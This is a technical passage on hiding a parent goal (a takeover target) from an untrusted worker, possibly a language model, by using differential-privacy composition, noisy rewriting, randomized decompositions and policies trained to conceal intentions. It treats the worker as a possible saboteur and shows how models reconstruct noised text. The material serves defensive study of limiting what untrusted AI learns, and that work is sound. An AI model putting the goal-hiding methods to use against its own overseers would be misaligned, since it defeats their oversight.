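For example, suppose the firm tells the researcher how many of its ten look-ups concern Belgium, adding enough random noise to hide the subject of any single look-up at ε = 1. Laplace noise, the standard choice, would be off by 1 on average. If one candidate needs ten Belgian look-ups and another needs none, the researcher sees a number near 10 or near 0, and half the time the loss reaches its maximum of 10.

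A single random choice therefore also counts only once toward the firm's total ε, however many subtasks come from it. If the firm picks a company by randomized response at ε = 3 and then sends all of that company's look-ups, everything after the pick is post-processing, so the total stays at 3 whether there are ten look-ups or 1,000.

Bai and colleagues handle secrets that strongly affect some entries and weakly affect the rest. They set aside the b entries most closely tied to the secret, and let a be the largest log-likelihood ratio between two values of the secret, based on the other entries. A mechanism that protects each entry with parameter ε then protects the secret with parameter bε + a.

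The term a counts only once toward the total privacy loss over several releases. With b = 3, a = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the loss is 0.8 for one release and 2.0 for five, rather than 4.0. But if the parent goal determines every subtask, leaving even one out of the group makes a infinite, so b must equal T and the result is group privacy again.

### Counting in bits

Mutual information has an addition rule of its own, the *chain rule*. For a goal G and subtasks S₁ to S_T,

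I(G; S₁, …, S_T) = I(G; S₁) + I(G; S₂ | S₁) + … + I(G; S_T | S₁, …, S_(T−1))

Each term is the information that a subtask adds to what the worker already has. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, connected these terms to ε, and Nuradha and Goldfeld extended the result to Pufferfish privacy. A release with parameter ε reveals at most ε²/2 nats, or ε nats if that is less. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

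A stream of T subtasks therefore reveals at most Tε²/2 nats. For 1,000 look-ups, this bound is 0.05 nats (0.07 bits) at ε = 0.01 and 7.2 bits at ε = 0.1. The larger bound guarantees no protection, because the target's identity contains only 6.6 bits. The two-look-up scheme reveals at most about 1.8 bits at ε = 0.1, a quarter of the general bound.

Fano's inequality limits how often a worker can correctly guess the goal from a given amount of information. In the standard form given by *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019), a worker with I nats of information about K equally likely goals guesses correctly with probability at most (I + ln 2)/ln K. For 0.05 nats and 100 companies, the limit is 16%. *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2022) calls an earlier closed-form bound based on Fano's inequality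 too loose for practical purposes, and computes the limit numerically instead. Solving the full inequality for the firm's case gives 5.5%, almost the same as the 5.6% from advanced composition.

The ε²/2 cap holds only when δ = 0. *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) shows that with even a tiny positive δ, a mechanism can reveal almost all the information in a large database. Less can leak when the list of possible goals is short, since a complete failure reveals only 6.6 bits when there are 100 companies.

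Nuradha and Goldfeld also show when the separate amounts can be added. If the decomposer measures the information each subtask reveals given all the earlier ones, the total is the sum. If it measures each subtask on its own, it has to add a correction for whatever the subtasks reveal about one another once the secret is known.

For example, suppose the target is either a brewer or a dairy, and the firm flips one coin to choose its first question, asking about hops on heads and milk on tails. Its second question is on the same subject if the target is the brewer and on the other subject if it is the dairy. Taken alone, each question is equally likely to be about hops or milk for either company, so each reveals zero bits. Together they identify the target, so the correction is one bit. If the firm flips a fresh coin for every question, and each question depends only on its own coin and the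 target, the correction is zero.

### Zero leakage once, full disclosure after two runs

When a scheme protects only part of the goal, using fresh randomness for each run is not enough. Bai and colleagues show that the Pufferfish mechanism mentioned earlier can fail on its second run.

The secret is a statement that is true of some datasets and false of others. The mechanism publishes an ordered pair of datasets. The left one is a dataset for which the statement is true, and the right one is a dataset for which it is false. One of the two is the real dataset, and the mechanism draws the other at random from the opposite kind. An observer whose prior matches the one the mechanism assumes learns nothing about the statement, because every pair is equally likely whether the statement is true or false of the real dataset.

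In the takeover example, suppose the list has 50 brewers and 50 dairies, all equally likely, and the firm wants to hide only which industry its target is in. It sends one set of look-ups for Brewer 17 and one for Dairy 32. The researcher still thinks the two industries are equally likely. For a second batch, the firm again pairs its real target with a random company from the other industry, sending look-ups for Brewer 17 and Dairy 5. Only Brewer 17 appears in both batches, so it must be the target. The industry stays hidden after two batches only if the firm happens to draw the same decoy twice, a one-in-50 chance. Any scheme that surrounds the same real item with fresh decoys each time has this weakness.

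The leakage was zero only with respect to the industry. The first batch already rules out 98 of the 100 companies, so the scheme would have failed the all-pairs bound from the start.

Bai and colleagues tried two fixes within the Pufferfish framework: protecting more secrets and guarding against many possible priors. For the first, they built a database of coin flips in which every flip is a secret, and a mechanism that again leaks nothing in one run. With either fix, an observer still needed only three runs on average to learn what the mechanism was hiding.

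They then worked out what is required for leakage to compose linearly, so that the total is no larger than the sum of the separate εs. For any dataset in which the secret has one value, the probability of each output must be at most e^ε times a weighted geometric average of that output's probabilities under datasets with the other value. This is because the output frequencies over many runs indicate which dataset was used, so averaging over a prior no longer hides anything. If the conditions must also hold after post-processing, each average has to reduce to a single dataset, which gives an inequality of the same form as differential privacy.

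The proof covers finite sets of datasets and outputs with δ = 0, and Bai and colleagues conjecture that similar results hold for positive δ. A firm that wants to hide only the industry should therefore start with a differentially private mechanism and work out how well it hides the industry.

### When later subtasks depend on earlier answers

Real jobs are usually adaptive: the firm reads an answer and then decides what to ask. The losses still add if each subtask meets its bound for every possible history. Let h be everything the worker has seen so far, including its own answers. For all candidate goals g and g′ and every h, the next subtask must satisfy

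Pr[s_t | g, h] ≤ e^(ε_t) · Pr[s_t | g′, h]

The proof multiplies these conditional probabilities as before. The reused coin fails the test because, after a first question about hops, a second question about hops is certain for the brewer and impossible for the dairy.

In the earlier groundwater permit example, a follow-up about other water sources has no finite ε if the firm asks it only when its target is a brewer. If the firm would ask it for every company on the list, the question adds no leakage, because the researcher could have predicted it.

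The theorems also cover a researcher who lies to influence the firm's next subtask. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) describes composition as a game in which an adversary sees each output and then picks the next private algorithm. The researcher has no more power than that adversary.

If the firm runs several lines of enquiry at once, the worker can use an answer in one to influence another. *Concurrent Composition of Differential Privacy* (2021) studies this interleaving. Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* that interleaving adds no privacy loss under any of the common forms of differential privacy.

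### Running accounts

Basic and advanced composition, as stated so far, require the decomposer to fix the number of subtasks and the ε of each one in advance. An adaptive job may need more subtasks than planned, or more revealing ones. Rogers and colleagues introduced two ways to track privacy loss as such a job runs. A *privacy filter* starts with a fixed budget and checks before each subtask whether the job can continue. A *privacy odometer* has no budget and gives an upper bound on the loss so far.

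The simplest filter adds up the εs. Suppose the firm sets a budget of 2.4 and has sent three subtasks with εs of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. It has 0.2 left, so the filter blocks a subtask with an ε of 0.3. Rogers and colleagues prove that this sum is valid both as a filter and as an odometer. They also show that the firm can't put the εs it ended up using into the advanced composition formula and treat the result as a guarantee.

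Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, built a filter that does achieve the advanced rate. When the δ of each subtask is 0, the firm has to stop before

√(2 ln(1/δ) · Σε²) + ½Σε²

exceeds its budget, where the sums include the next subtask. With a budget of 2.4 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this allows about 1,900 look-ups at ε = 0.01. Simple addition allows 240.

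An odometer is harder to build than a filter because its bound on leakage has to hold at every moment. A random walk may be unlikely to be above a certain line at step 1,000 but much more likely to have crossed it at some point by then. Whitehouse and colleagues built odometers that match advanced composition at one moment chosen in advance, or at all moments to within a small factor. If a decomposer's risk limit is already set, it should therefore use a filter.

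Some software tracks the full probability distribution of the privacy loss instead of a single ε. This gives tighter totals when the whole plan is fixed in advance, but *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026) shows that a filter based on this method can exceed its budget after only two adaptive steps. Simply adding the εs avoids this problem. Regehr and colleagues show that with the common (ε, δ) version of the filter, the true parameters exceed the intended ones by at most a polylogarithmic factor.

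Another approach measures what the stream has actually revealed. *Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* (2023) develops such a filter for local differential privacy. The firm could calculate how likely its stream so far would be under each of the 100 candidate companies, and stop if the next look-up could push the ratio between any two of these probabilities above e^2.4. Because the evidence from different look-ups partly cancels, the two-look-up scheme at ε = 0.01 could typically run for several thousand look-ups. But the firm must know the exact probability of each look-up under every candidate, which is difficult if a language model writes the look-ups.

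With any of these accounting methods, the firm must base its decision to stop only on what the worker has already seen. A filter doesn't account for what the firm reveals by stopping as soon as it has the fact it needs, as in the hops-and-milk scheme.

When the budget runs out, the firm can end the job, continue with only those subtasks it would send in exactly the same way for every company, or give the remaining work to a new worker. The new worker's account starts at zero only if that worker can't see the earlier stream or pool notes with the old one. The old worker's account doesn't reset with time, so look-ups about the same target a year later add to it.

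### Workers without memory

A language model that starts each subtask in a fresh context can't combine information from different subtasks by itself. In the long job at ε = 0.1, each call would have at most a 1.1% chance of guessing the target, whether it was the first call or the thousandth. This per-call limit matters most when the worry is sabotage by the model rather than a leak.

The δs still add up. If each call has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing the target outright, the chance that at least one of 1,000 calls does so is about one in 1,000, and one such call may be enough for sabotage.

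Even if the model retains nothing between calls, it receives part of the earlier stream again whenever the firm pastes a summary of earlier results into a new prompt. The ε for that call then has to cover the summary as well as the new question.

If the company that hosts the model keeps the prompts and can link them to the firm's account, anyone who reads the log can see all 1,000 look-ups, as the researcher did. That reader would guess the target correctly about 20% of the time, or about 87% of the time after a rumour had narrowed the list to two companies. Deleting the log afterwards helps only if nobody has read or copied it. Unless the firm can verify that the host keeps no log, it should calculate the total leakage for all 1,000 calls.

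## Putting noise into the wording of subtasks

The composition rules need an ε for each subtask. One way to get it is to write the subtask as usual, then randomise its wording through *differentially private text rewriting* before the worker sees it. Researchers developed this technique mainly to hide who wrote a text, or personal details in it, but the takeover firm could run the same software on its look-ups.

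### Replacing words one at a time

The older approach relies on *word embeddings*, which place every word in a vocabulary at a point in space so that words with similar meanings lie close together. Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, describe the usual procedure. For each word in the text, the program:

1. finds the word's point in the embedding space;
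2. adds a random shift, which tends to be larger when ε is smaller;
3. outputs a word that lies close to the shifted point.

With little noise, "hops" might become "barley". With a lot, it could become "curtain".

The guarantee is a form of metric privacy. For two texts x and x′ with the same number of words n, and any output z,

Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^(ε·D) · Pr[M(x′) = z], where D = d(x₁, x′₁) + … + d(xₙ, x′ₙ)

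and d is the distance between two words in the embedding space. Positions where the texts have the same word add nothing to D. "Price of hops in Belgium" and "price of milk in Belgium" differ in one position, so only the distance between hops and milk counts.

The guarantee does not cover texts of different lengths, because the output always has as many words as the input. A five-word output therefore rules out every six-word look-up, and the firm would have to write its look-ups to the same length for every candidate company. Words missing from the vocabulary are another problem. In one test, Mattern and colleagues left such words unchanged to keep the text readable, and they note that this breaks differential privacy. In a look-up, the missing words are likely to be brand names and technical terms, which reveal the most.

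### Paraphrasing with a language model

A language model can instead rewrite the whole text. It produces the new version one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it scores every token in its vocabulary, then picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(score/T). Raising the *temperature* T makes the model pick low-scoring tokens more often.

Mattern and colleagues point out that this is a case of the *exponential mechanism*, a standard differentially private way to choose among options with scores. If every score lies in a range of width Δ, each token has

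ε = 2Δ/T

and a paraphrase of n tokens has a total of nε. This guarantee covers any two input texts, including texts of different lengths.

A language model's raw scores have no upper or lower limit, as *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting* (2026) notes, so raising the temperature gives no privacy guarantee unless the program also clips the scores. *With Privacy, Size Matters* (2025) gives typical settings for a paraphraser called DP-Prompt: clip the scores to between −95 and 8, rescale them to between 0 and 1, and use a temperature from 1.25 to 1.75. The formula then gives an ε per token from 1.6 down to 1.14.

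At those values of ε, the wording can keep very little of its meaning. With the scores bounded this way, no token can be more than e^(ε/2) times as likely as any other, which is a factor of 2.2 at ε = 1.6. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and giving the right one an even chance against 30,000 others requires e^(ε/2) to be at least 30,000, or an ε of about 21 per token. A 20-token look-up would then need a total ε of more than 400.

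Mattern and colleagues report fluent paraphrases even at ε = 0.05, where all tokens should be almost equally likely by this arithmetic. Their experiments therefore probably didn't keep the sampling within the bounds the guarantee requires.

### The same ε can mean very different things

Some systems, such as DP-BART, add noise once for the whole text. DP-BART compresses a text into a list of numbers, adds noise to the list and uses a language model to turn the result back into words. Its ε covers the whole text, while DP-Prompt's covers a single token.

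In *Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (2026) compared six rewriting systems by testing how often an attacker could trace a rewritten text to its source. In one test, they showed a language model the rewritten text and two candidate originals, asked it which was the source, and converted its success rate over 10,000 trials into an empirical ε. The empirical ε for DP-BART was close to zero even when the stated ε was 1,000. It was much higher for DP-Prompt and the other token-level systems.

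Their sample outputs come from a short customer review that ended with a plea not to share the writer's name. At a stated ε of 1,000, DP-Prompt returned the review almost word for word, while DP-BART produced an unrelated invitation to click for the latest edition. At ε = 10, DP-Prompt returned a string of unconnected words and DP-BART returned nothing.

An attacker's failure is also weaker evidence of privacy than a proof. When Li and colleagues compared DP-BART's lists of numbers from before and after the noise was added, instead of the finished text, they could match them almost perfectly. Most of the apparent protection came from the decoder writing irrelevant text.

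### The budget for a whole text

The per-word losses add up quickly. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* (Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues, 2025) used Yelp reviews averaging about 208 words. At ε = 1 per word, the budget for an average review is about 208. Even if each word in one text is only one unit of distance from the matching word in another, that budget allows an output to be 10⁹⁰ times as likely under one text as under the other. Mattern and colleagues warned in 2022 that metric privacy can hide this growth, because the distance summed over all the words grows with the text while the stated ε stays the same.

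Ten look-ups of 20 words each total 200 words, about the length of one of these reviews. They all depend on the target, so the takeover firm's limit of 2.4 has to cover all 200 words. That allows an ε of 0.012 per word under basic composition and about 0.03 under advanced composition. A paraphraser with ε = 0.03 per token can't make any token more than 1.5% likelier than any other, so its output would be close to random.

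One response is to divide the privacy budget unevenly among words. In *Spend Your Budget Wisely*, Meisenbacher, Lee and Matthes (2025) score each word's sensitivity by five methods, which include checking whether it is a name and measuring how much the text's meaning changes without it. More sensitive words get a smaller share of the budget and therefore more noise. For DP-BART, which they apply to whole sentences, each sentence's budget is the sum of its words' shares.

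They tested this on Yelp reviews by ten authors, with an attacker trained on rewritten reviews. With DP-BART and a budget of 1,500 per review, the attacker named the right author 68% of the time when the budget was even and 39% when it was uneven, compared with 96% on the original reviews. But a sentiment classifier scored 93.5% on the unevenly noised text, which is the share of positive reviews, so it did no better than always answering "positive". With the word-level system, at ε = 0.5 per word, the uneven budget lowered the attacker's score only from 92% to 88%.

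The formal guarantee also becomes doubtful, because the program calculates the shares from the private text. The amount of noise then depends on the secret, and adding up the εs no longer proves the stated total. The program also leaves common words such as "the" unchanged, which by itself rules out a finite ε between texts where those words differ.

For a decomposer, the idea works better in reverse. The firm can leave unchanged the words that would be the same for every candidate company and add noise only to the words that differ. With word replacement, the unchanged words use none of the privacy budget. But in the takeover job, the researcher needs the words that differ in order to answer.

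### Language models can undo much of the noise

Rewritten text still contains clues, and language models are good at combining them. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, applied word replacement to short Wikipedia passages and asked models to restore the originals. At ε = 8 per word, a passage about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest in Copenhagen no longer named the city or country. "Netherlands" appeared nearby, but "Eurovision" and "2014" remained. GPT-4 restored Copenhagen, the previous year's winning song and the name of the venue.

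At ε = 12, GPT-4o succeeded on 91% of passages and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 94%, but the attack had little effect at small values of ε. Pang and colleagues used a lenient measure, counting a success if the model recovered at least one altered detail, such as a name or date. The models had probably seen the passages in training, which would have helped them. A worker guessing a takeover target has a similar advantage, though, since facts about well-known companies are also in the training data.

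Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues ran a broader test on reviews, mental health posts and emails. They gave each model three pairs of original and noised texts and asked it to restore the rest. The restored texts were almost always closer in meaning to the originals than the noised versions were. For Yelp reviews that SanText noised at an average ε of 1 per word, GPT-4o mini raised the average similarity from 0.42 to 0.62, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

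Restoration had a mixed effect on how well an attacker could identify a text's author. In a test on emails from the energy company Enron, an attacker trained on original emails named the right sender for 38% of unaltered emails. After another system added noise at ε = 1 per word, the attacker's success rate was 13% before restoration and 32% after it. But on heavily noised Yelp reviews, restoration cut the success rate from 74% to 26% for an attacker trained on similarly processed text, probably because the model's style masked the author's. Meisenbacher and colleagues therefore suggest that users run the restoration step themselves before releasing a text. That might help hide an author, but it does little to hide a parent goal, because restoration tends to bring back the topic, which is what the worker wants to know.

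Adding noise to individual letters has the same problem. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies randomized response to every character and relies on a language model being able to restore common words but not rare ones such as names. This suits prompts whose secrets are rare words, but a takeover look-up can reveal its target through common words such as "groundwater" and "sugar", which the model could restore.

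The bound still holds after restoration, by the post-processing rule, but with a total ε of several hundred it rules out almost nothing an attacker might conclude. A strong model can also draw conclusions that weaker attackers miss. Mattern and colleagues tested word replacement at ε = 10 on film reviews by ten authors. It looked effective against a classifier trained on the original reviews, which scored 0.28 at identifying who wrote each review (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but a classifier trained on noised reviews scored 0.90.

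### What the noise does to the answers

Rewriting also damages the question that the worker has to answer. Mai, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusionPrompt*, used two rewriting methods as baselines for their own scheme, which hides real questions among fake ones. They set ε to 10 and sent the rewritten questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps, MuSiQue has questions that combine several facts, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The ranges below cover the different models:

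| What the model received | StrategyQA, AUC | MuSiQue, exact match | MMLU, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, online model | 0.74–0.80 | 0.44–0.56 | 0.71–0.92 |
| Question after word replacement, online model | 0.50–0.51 | 0.01 | 0.36–0.47 |
| Question after private paraphrasing, online model | 0.48–0.53 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.46–0.58 |
| Original question, small model run by the user | 0.58–0.63 | 0.23–0.32 | 0.54–0.60 |

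The rewritten StrategyQA questions were useless, since an AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing. On MuSiQue, about one answer in 100 was exactly right after word replacement. On both tests, a user would have done better with Llama 2 7B or Vicuna 13B, small models they could run on their own hardware without revealing anything to anyone.

The user doesn't get the strongest protection in return either. When Mai and colleagues tried to infer people's gender from noised tweets, their attack kept getting less accurate until they had lowered ε to about 1.

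Newer models may answer garbled questions better than these did. But a model can answer a garbled question correctly only by recovering the original question, which also reveals the topic. Noise that hides the topic therefore also prevents a correct answer.

### Why a topic survives the noise

The parent goal affects many subtasks, so the worker can compare them and average out the noise. The decomposer can't do this, because it usually needs a separate answer to each question.

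Suppose the target belongs to one of ten industries and each look-up has to name the industry. The firm applies randomized response to that word with ε = 1, so each look-up names the right industry with probability e/(e + 9), or 23%, and each wrong one with probability 8.5%. Over 100 look-ups, the researcher would see the right industry about 23 times on average and each of the others eight or nine times. Picking the most frequent one would be right about 97% of the time. The firm would also get about 77 answers on the wrong industry.

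Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, measured this kind of averaging on numerical data. They invented 60 small firms with known prices and costs, had each send 16 business questions about the same figures, and disguised the figures before an attacker saw them. The attacker knew the disguise method and typical figures for each industry, and could link all of a firm's questions. It tried to estimate the profit margin on one product to within five percentage points.

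One of the disguises was the released code from *Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov and colleagues, 2025), which adds fresh noise to the sensitive numbers in each prompt. At ε = 2 per number, the attacker found the margin 18.9% of the time from one question and 51.1% of the time from all 16. Someone who knew only the industry's typical margin would have been right 20% of the time, so a test on a single prompt would have found no leak. At ε = 0.5, the rate rose by only 8 points, but the noise in each number was also much larger.

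Reusing the same disguise largely prevents averaging. Li, Zhao and colleagues also tested a method that uses a secret map to replace numbers with others in the same order of size. Over 16 questions, their attacker's success rate at finding the margin rose by 30 points when each question used a new map, but by less than one point when every question used the same map. This fits the earlier rule that a single random choice counts only once toward the total ε.

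However, reusing a replacement doesn't make the answers useful if the replacement changed the topic. If the software turns "brewery" into "bakery" in the first look-up and keeps that replacement, the researcher can't average out the noise, but all ten answers the firm receives are about bakeries instead of breweries.

### Numbers that tolerate rounding

Noise is more useful when a slightly altered question has nearly the same answer. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues divide the sensitive parts of a prompt by whether the answer depends on their value or only on their format. Their tool replaces a credit card number with an encrypted number in the same format, and adds metric-privacy noise to an age or a salary. They report that answers stay useful.

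In the takeover job, the firm might ask what interest rate a family-owned manufacturer with revenue of €412 million would pay on a loan. A figure of €395 million would probably get the same answer. If the firm adds Laplace noise with an average size of €20 million, it is at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely to send any given number if the target is one company as if it is another whose revenue differs by €10 million. For two companies €200 million apart, the factor can reach e^10, or about 22,000, so the noise hides the target only among companies with similar revenue. If the firm needs the figure again, it should send the same noisy number.

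Noise would be a poor choice if the answer changed abruptly at some value, such as a revenue threshold for merger review. The range of the noise also has to be independent of the secret. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that the released Prϵϵmpt code picks the range of possible outputs according to the size of the true number. It can output 2 for 99 but never for 100, so an output of 2 rules out 100, and no finite ε satisfies differential privacy for that pair of inputs.

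The bound for a noisy number applies to the parent goal only if the rest of the stream would be the same for every candidate. The firm could word the loan question identically for all 100 companies and change only the revenue figure. If it asks about loans to breweries, the noise on the revenue does not hide the industry.

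## Choosing at random among alternative decompositions

Noise in the wording damages the question the worker has to answer. A decomposer can avoid this by writing every subtask clearly and randomising which subtasks it sends. Most jobs allow several *decompositions*, lists of subtasks that would each answer the parent question. To forecast a brewer's costs, the takeover firm could ask about hops and barley, or about energy, wages and packaging. The second list would also work for a dairy, so the researcher learns much less from it.

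### One distribution for each goal

A *randomized decomposition* gives each candidate goal g a probability distribution P_g over subtask streams. When the parent goal is g, the decomposer sends stream s with probability P_g(s). With δ = 0, the privacy parameter is the largest log-ratio between two goals' probabilities for the same stream:

ε = max ln(P_g(s) / P_g′(s)), over all goals g and g′ and all streams s

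As shown earlier, a fixed decomposition has an infinite ε unless every candidate goal uses the same stream, in which case ε is 0.

Random choice alone doesn't help. Suppose the firm writes 50 lists of look-ups for the brewer and 50 for the dairy, with no list in both sets. However it chooses among the 50, the researcher can identify the company from the list that arrives. Randomness hides the goal only where the streams of different goals overlap. For two equally likely goals, the best guesser picks whichever goal makes the stream more probable, and is right with probability

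1 − ½ · Σ_s min(P₁(s), P₂(s))

The sum measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is 0 when the goals have no streams in common, so the guess is always correct, and 1 when the distributions are identical, so the guess is correct 50% of the time.

### Two goals with one decomposition in common

Suppose the target is either a brewer or a dairy, with equal probability, and the firm wants to know whether the target's costs will rise next year. The plan specific to each company gives the right forecast 90% of the time. A shared plan, covering energy, wages and packaging, is right 80% of the time for either company.

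If the firm uses the shared plan with probability p, its accuracy is 90 − 10p percent. The researcher can identify the company with certainty from a company's own plan but has to guess at random between the two companies when given the shared plan, so the probability of guessing correctly is (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2.

| Probability of the shared plan | Accuracy of the forecast | Guess probability, one forecast | Guess probability, ten forecasts with fresh draws |
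|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 55% | 83% |
| 0.99 | 80.1% | 50.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Each extra point of accuracy raises the guess probability by five points. That probability is an average across jobs. At p = 0.9, the researcher learns everything in one job out of ten and nothing in the rest. Under the definition, ε is infinite when δ = 0, and the scheme meets ε = 0 only with δ = 0.1, which is far above any sensible value.

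The last column assumes that the firm wants ten forecasts about the same target and draws a plan separately for each. At p = 0.9, the chance of drawing the company's own plan at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the firm instead draws once and uses that plan for all ten forecasts, the guess probability stays at 55%.

For a finite ε, the firm would sometimes have to send the dairy's plan when the target is the brewer, and the reverse. Suppose the wrong company's plan is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. If the firm sends the right company's plan with probability a, the wrong company's with probability b, and the shared plan otherwise, its accuracy is

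80 + 10a − 30b percent

The bound requires a ≤ e^ε · b, so these extra plans improve on the shared plan only if e^ε is more than 3 (ε above about 1.1). For smaller ε, the firm should always send the shared plan, which reveals nothing. For larger ε, accuracy is highest if the firm drops the shared plan and uses randomized response between the other two. With e^ε = 5, the forecast and the researcher's guess are both right 83% of the time.

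The firm could get the same accuracy by using the shared plan with probability 2/3, as in the first scheme. The researcher would then be right only 67% of the time, but would know the company for certain in a third of jobs. Under randomized response, the researcher is never more than 83% sure. The choice depends on whether the firm is more concerned about the researcher making a probable guess or knowing the company for certain.

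### Storing the draw

Repeated draws cause the same problem in software that collects statistics from users. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a system that Google used in its Chrome browser. It gives the example of a person who answers the same yes-or-no question 100 times with fresh coin flips, using the version of randomized response that is truthful three times in four. If 75 of the answers are "yes", the chance that the truth is "no" is about 10⁻²⁴.

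RAPPOR therefore draws one noisy answer for each true value, stores it, and uses it in place of the truth from then on, so the draw counts only once toward ε. The takeover firm can do the same by storing the plan it randomly chose with the target's name.

This has two limits that also matter for subtasks. First, Erlingsson and colleagues warn that the protection weakens when the true value changes predictably, as it would for someone who reports their age in days every morning. A firm that gives up on a brewer and turns to the brewer's closest rival has a similar problem, because the second draw also leaks information about the first target. Second, a stored answer can link jobs to each other, since a researcher who sees the same unusual plan twice may conclude that both jobs come from one client. RAPPOR makes such linking harder by adding fresh noise to the stored answer.

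### Four goals with nothing in common

Sometimes no plan serves two goals. Suppose the firm's list has narrowed to a brewer, a soft-drink maker, a toymaker and a furniture maker, each with its own plan. Half the time the firm sends the true target's plan. Otherwise it picks one of the four at random, with equal probability, and sends that company's plan.

The true target's plan is sent with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, and each of the others with probability 1/8. The ratio of these probabilities is 5, so ε = ln 5, or about 1.6. The firm gets useful answers 62.5% of the time.

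This is the randomized response for several secrets introduced earlier, with K = 4 and e^ε = 5. *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016), which calls it *k-ary randomized response*, compares ways to estimate statistics about a population and finds this mechanism close to the best when ε is large but not when ε is small. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (2014) proves that the mechanism is the best way to keep two populations distinguishable once ε is large enough. Neither result shows what is best for a decomposer, which has one secret and needs usable answers about it.

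For K goals and a probability λ of following the true one outright, the same calculation gives

ε = ln(1 + λK/(1 − λ))

A half-and-half mixture over 100 companies has ε = ln 101, or about 4.6, because the firm sends each wrong company's plan in only one of every 200 jobs. To keep ε at ln 5 with 100 companies, the firm would have to accept getting useful answers in fewer than 5% of jobs.

With four separate plans, the researcher's best guess is the company whose plan arrived, so the guess is right exactly when the answers are useful. Plans that serve more than one company break this link. Suppose the firm finds a drinks plan that works for both the brewer and the soft-drink maker, and a household-goods plan that works for the other two:

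| Plan | Brewer | Soft-drink maker | Toymaker | Furniture maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Household goods | 1/6 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

The ratio within each row is still at most 5, so ε hasn't changed. But the firm now gets useful answers 83% of the time, and the researcher correctly guesses the company only 42% of the time. Finding shared plans can therefore improve usefulness and privacy at the same time, which adjusting the probabilities cannot do.

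With either version, the firm must accept a useless draw, because redrawing until the right plan comes up would repeat the mistake of the hops-and-milk scheme.

### When a language model writes the subtasks

All these calculations assume that the firm knows P_g(s). It doesn't know this if it gives a language model the target's name and asks for a varied list of look-ups. The output is random, and the model's token probabilities may be available, but a bound has to cover every text the model could write for any candidate company.

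The worst-case ε grows quickly with the length of the list. If naming a different target changes the probability of each token by up to 5%, a list of 200 tokens can have an ε of nearly 10. Many systems also discard improbable tokens before sampling, which can make a word possible for one company and impossible for another. Testing a thousand sample lists would show how much a typical list reveals, but it could easily miss a rare list that mentions hops.

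The firm can get a provable bound by separating the choice from the writing:

1. Before it looks at the true target, it writes a catalogue of plans. Each entry fixes the subject, order, number and timing of the look-ups, and the rules for any follow-up questions.
2. It fills in a table like the one above, with a probability Q_g(c) for every goal g and entry c. The largest log-ratio within any row is ε.
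3. An ordinary random number generator, with a secret seed, draws an entry from the true target's column.
4. A language model that sees only the drawn entry writes the look-ups.

Let W(s | c) be the probability that the model writes stream s from entry c. The firm doesn't need to know this number, because it is the same for every goal:

P_g(s) = Σ_c Q_g(c) · W(s | c) ≤ e^ε · Σ_c Q_g′(c) · W(s | c) = e^ε · P_g′(s)

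By the post-processing rule, the model can word the look-ups in any way without weakening the privacy guarantee, because it has no information about the target beyond the drawn entry.

This separation is easy to break by accident. If someone adds the name of the target to the prompt "for context", the model may write "beer cans" where the entry says "packaging". A quality check that uses the target to reject unsuitable lists has the same effect as drawing again. Asking a language model to pick an entry "at random" is also unsafe, because its actual probabilities may differ from those in the table. The wording step can read the researcher's earlier answers, which the researcher already knows, but must not read the firm's notes on what those answers mean for the bid. The part of the program that combines the answers needs the target, so it must not send anything back to the wording step.

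The catalogue makes the firm less flexible. If an answer reveals a problem that no entry covers, the firm has to investigate it privately, ask a question that it would have asked for every candidate, or count the new question against its privacy budget.

### Policies trained to hide the goal

Writing a catalogue is hard when each step depends on the results of many earlier ones. An alternative is to train a program to choose steps that reveal little. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) did this in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Their program, "Alice", is given the goal of each episode, and an observer, "Bob", has to infer it from Alice's behaviour.

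Alice's *policy* π_g(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. Averaging it over the goals gives a *base policy* π₀(a | s), which predicts Alice's actions without knowledge of the goal. Training maximises

expected reward + β · I(A; G | S)

where the second term is the mutual information between action and goal, given the state. A negative β teaches Alice to hide the goal, and a positive β teaches her to reveal it. The information term equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, Σ_a π_g(a | s) · ln(π_g(a | s)/π₀(a | s)). This is zero in any state where Alice would act the same way for every goal.

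The training procedure repeats these steps:

1. Draw a goal and run an episode.
2. At each step, calculate the divergence, multiply it by β and add the result to the reward.
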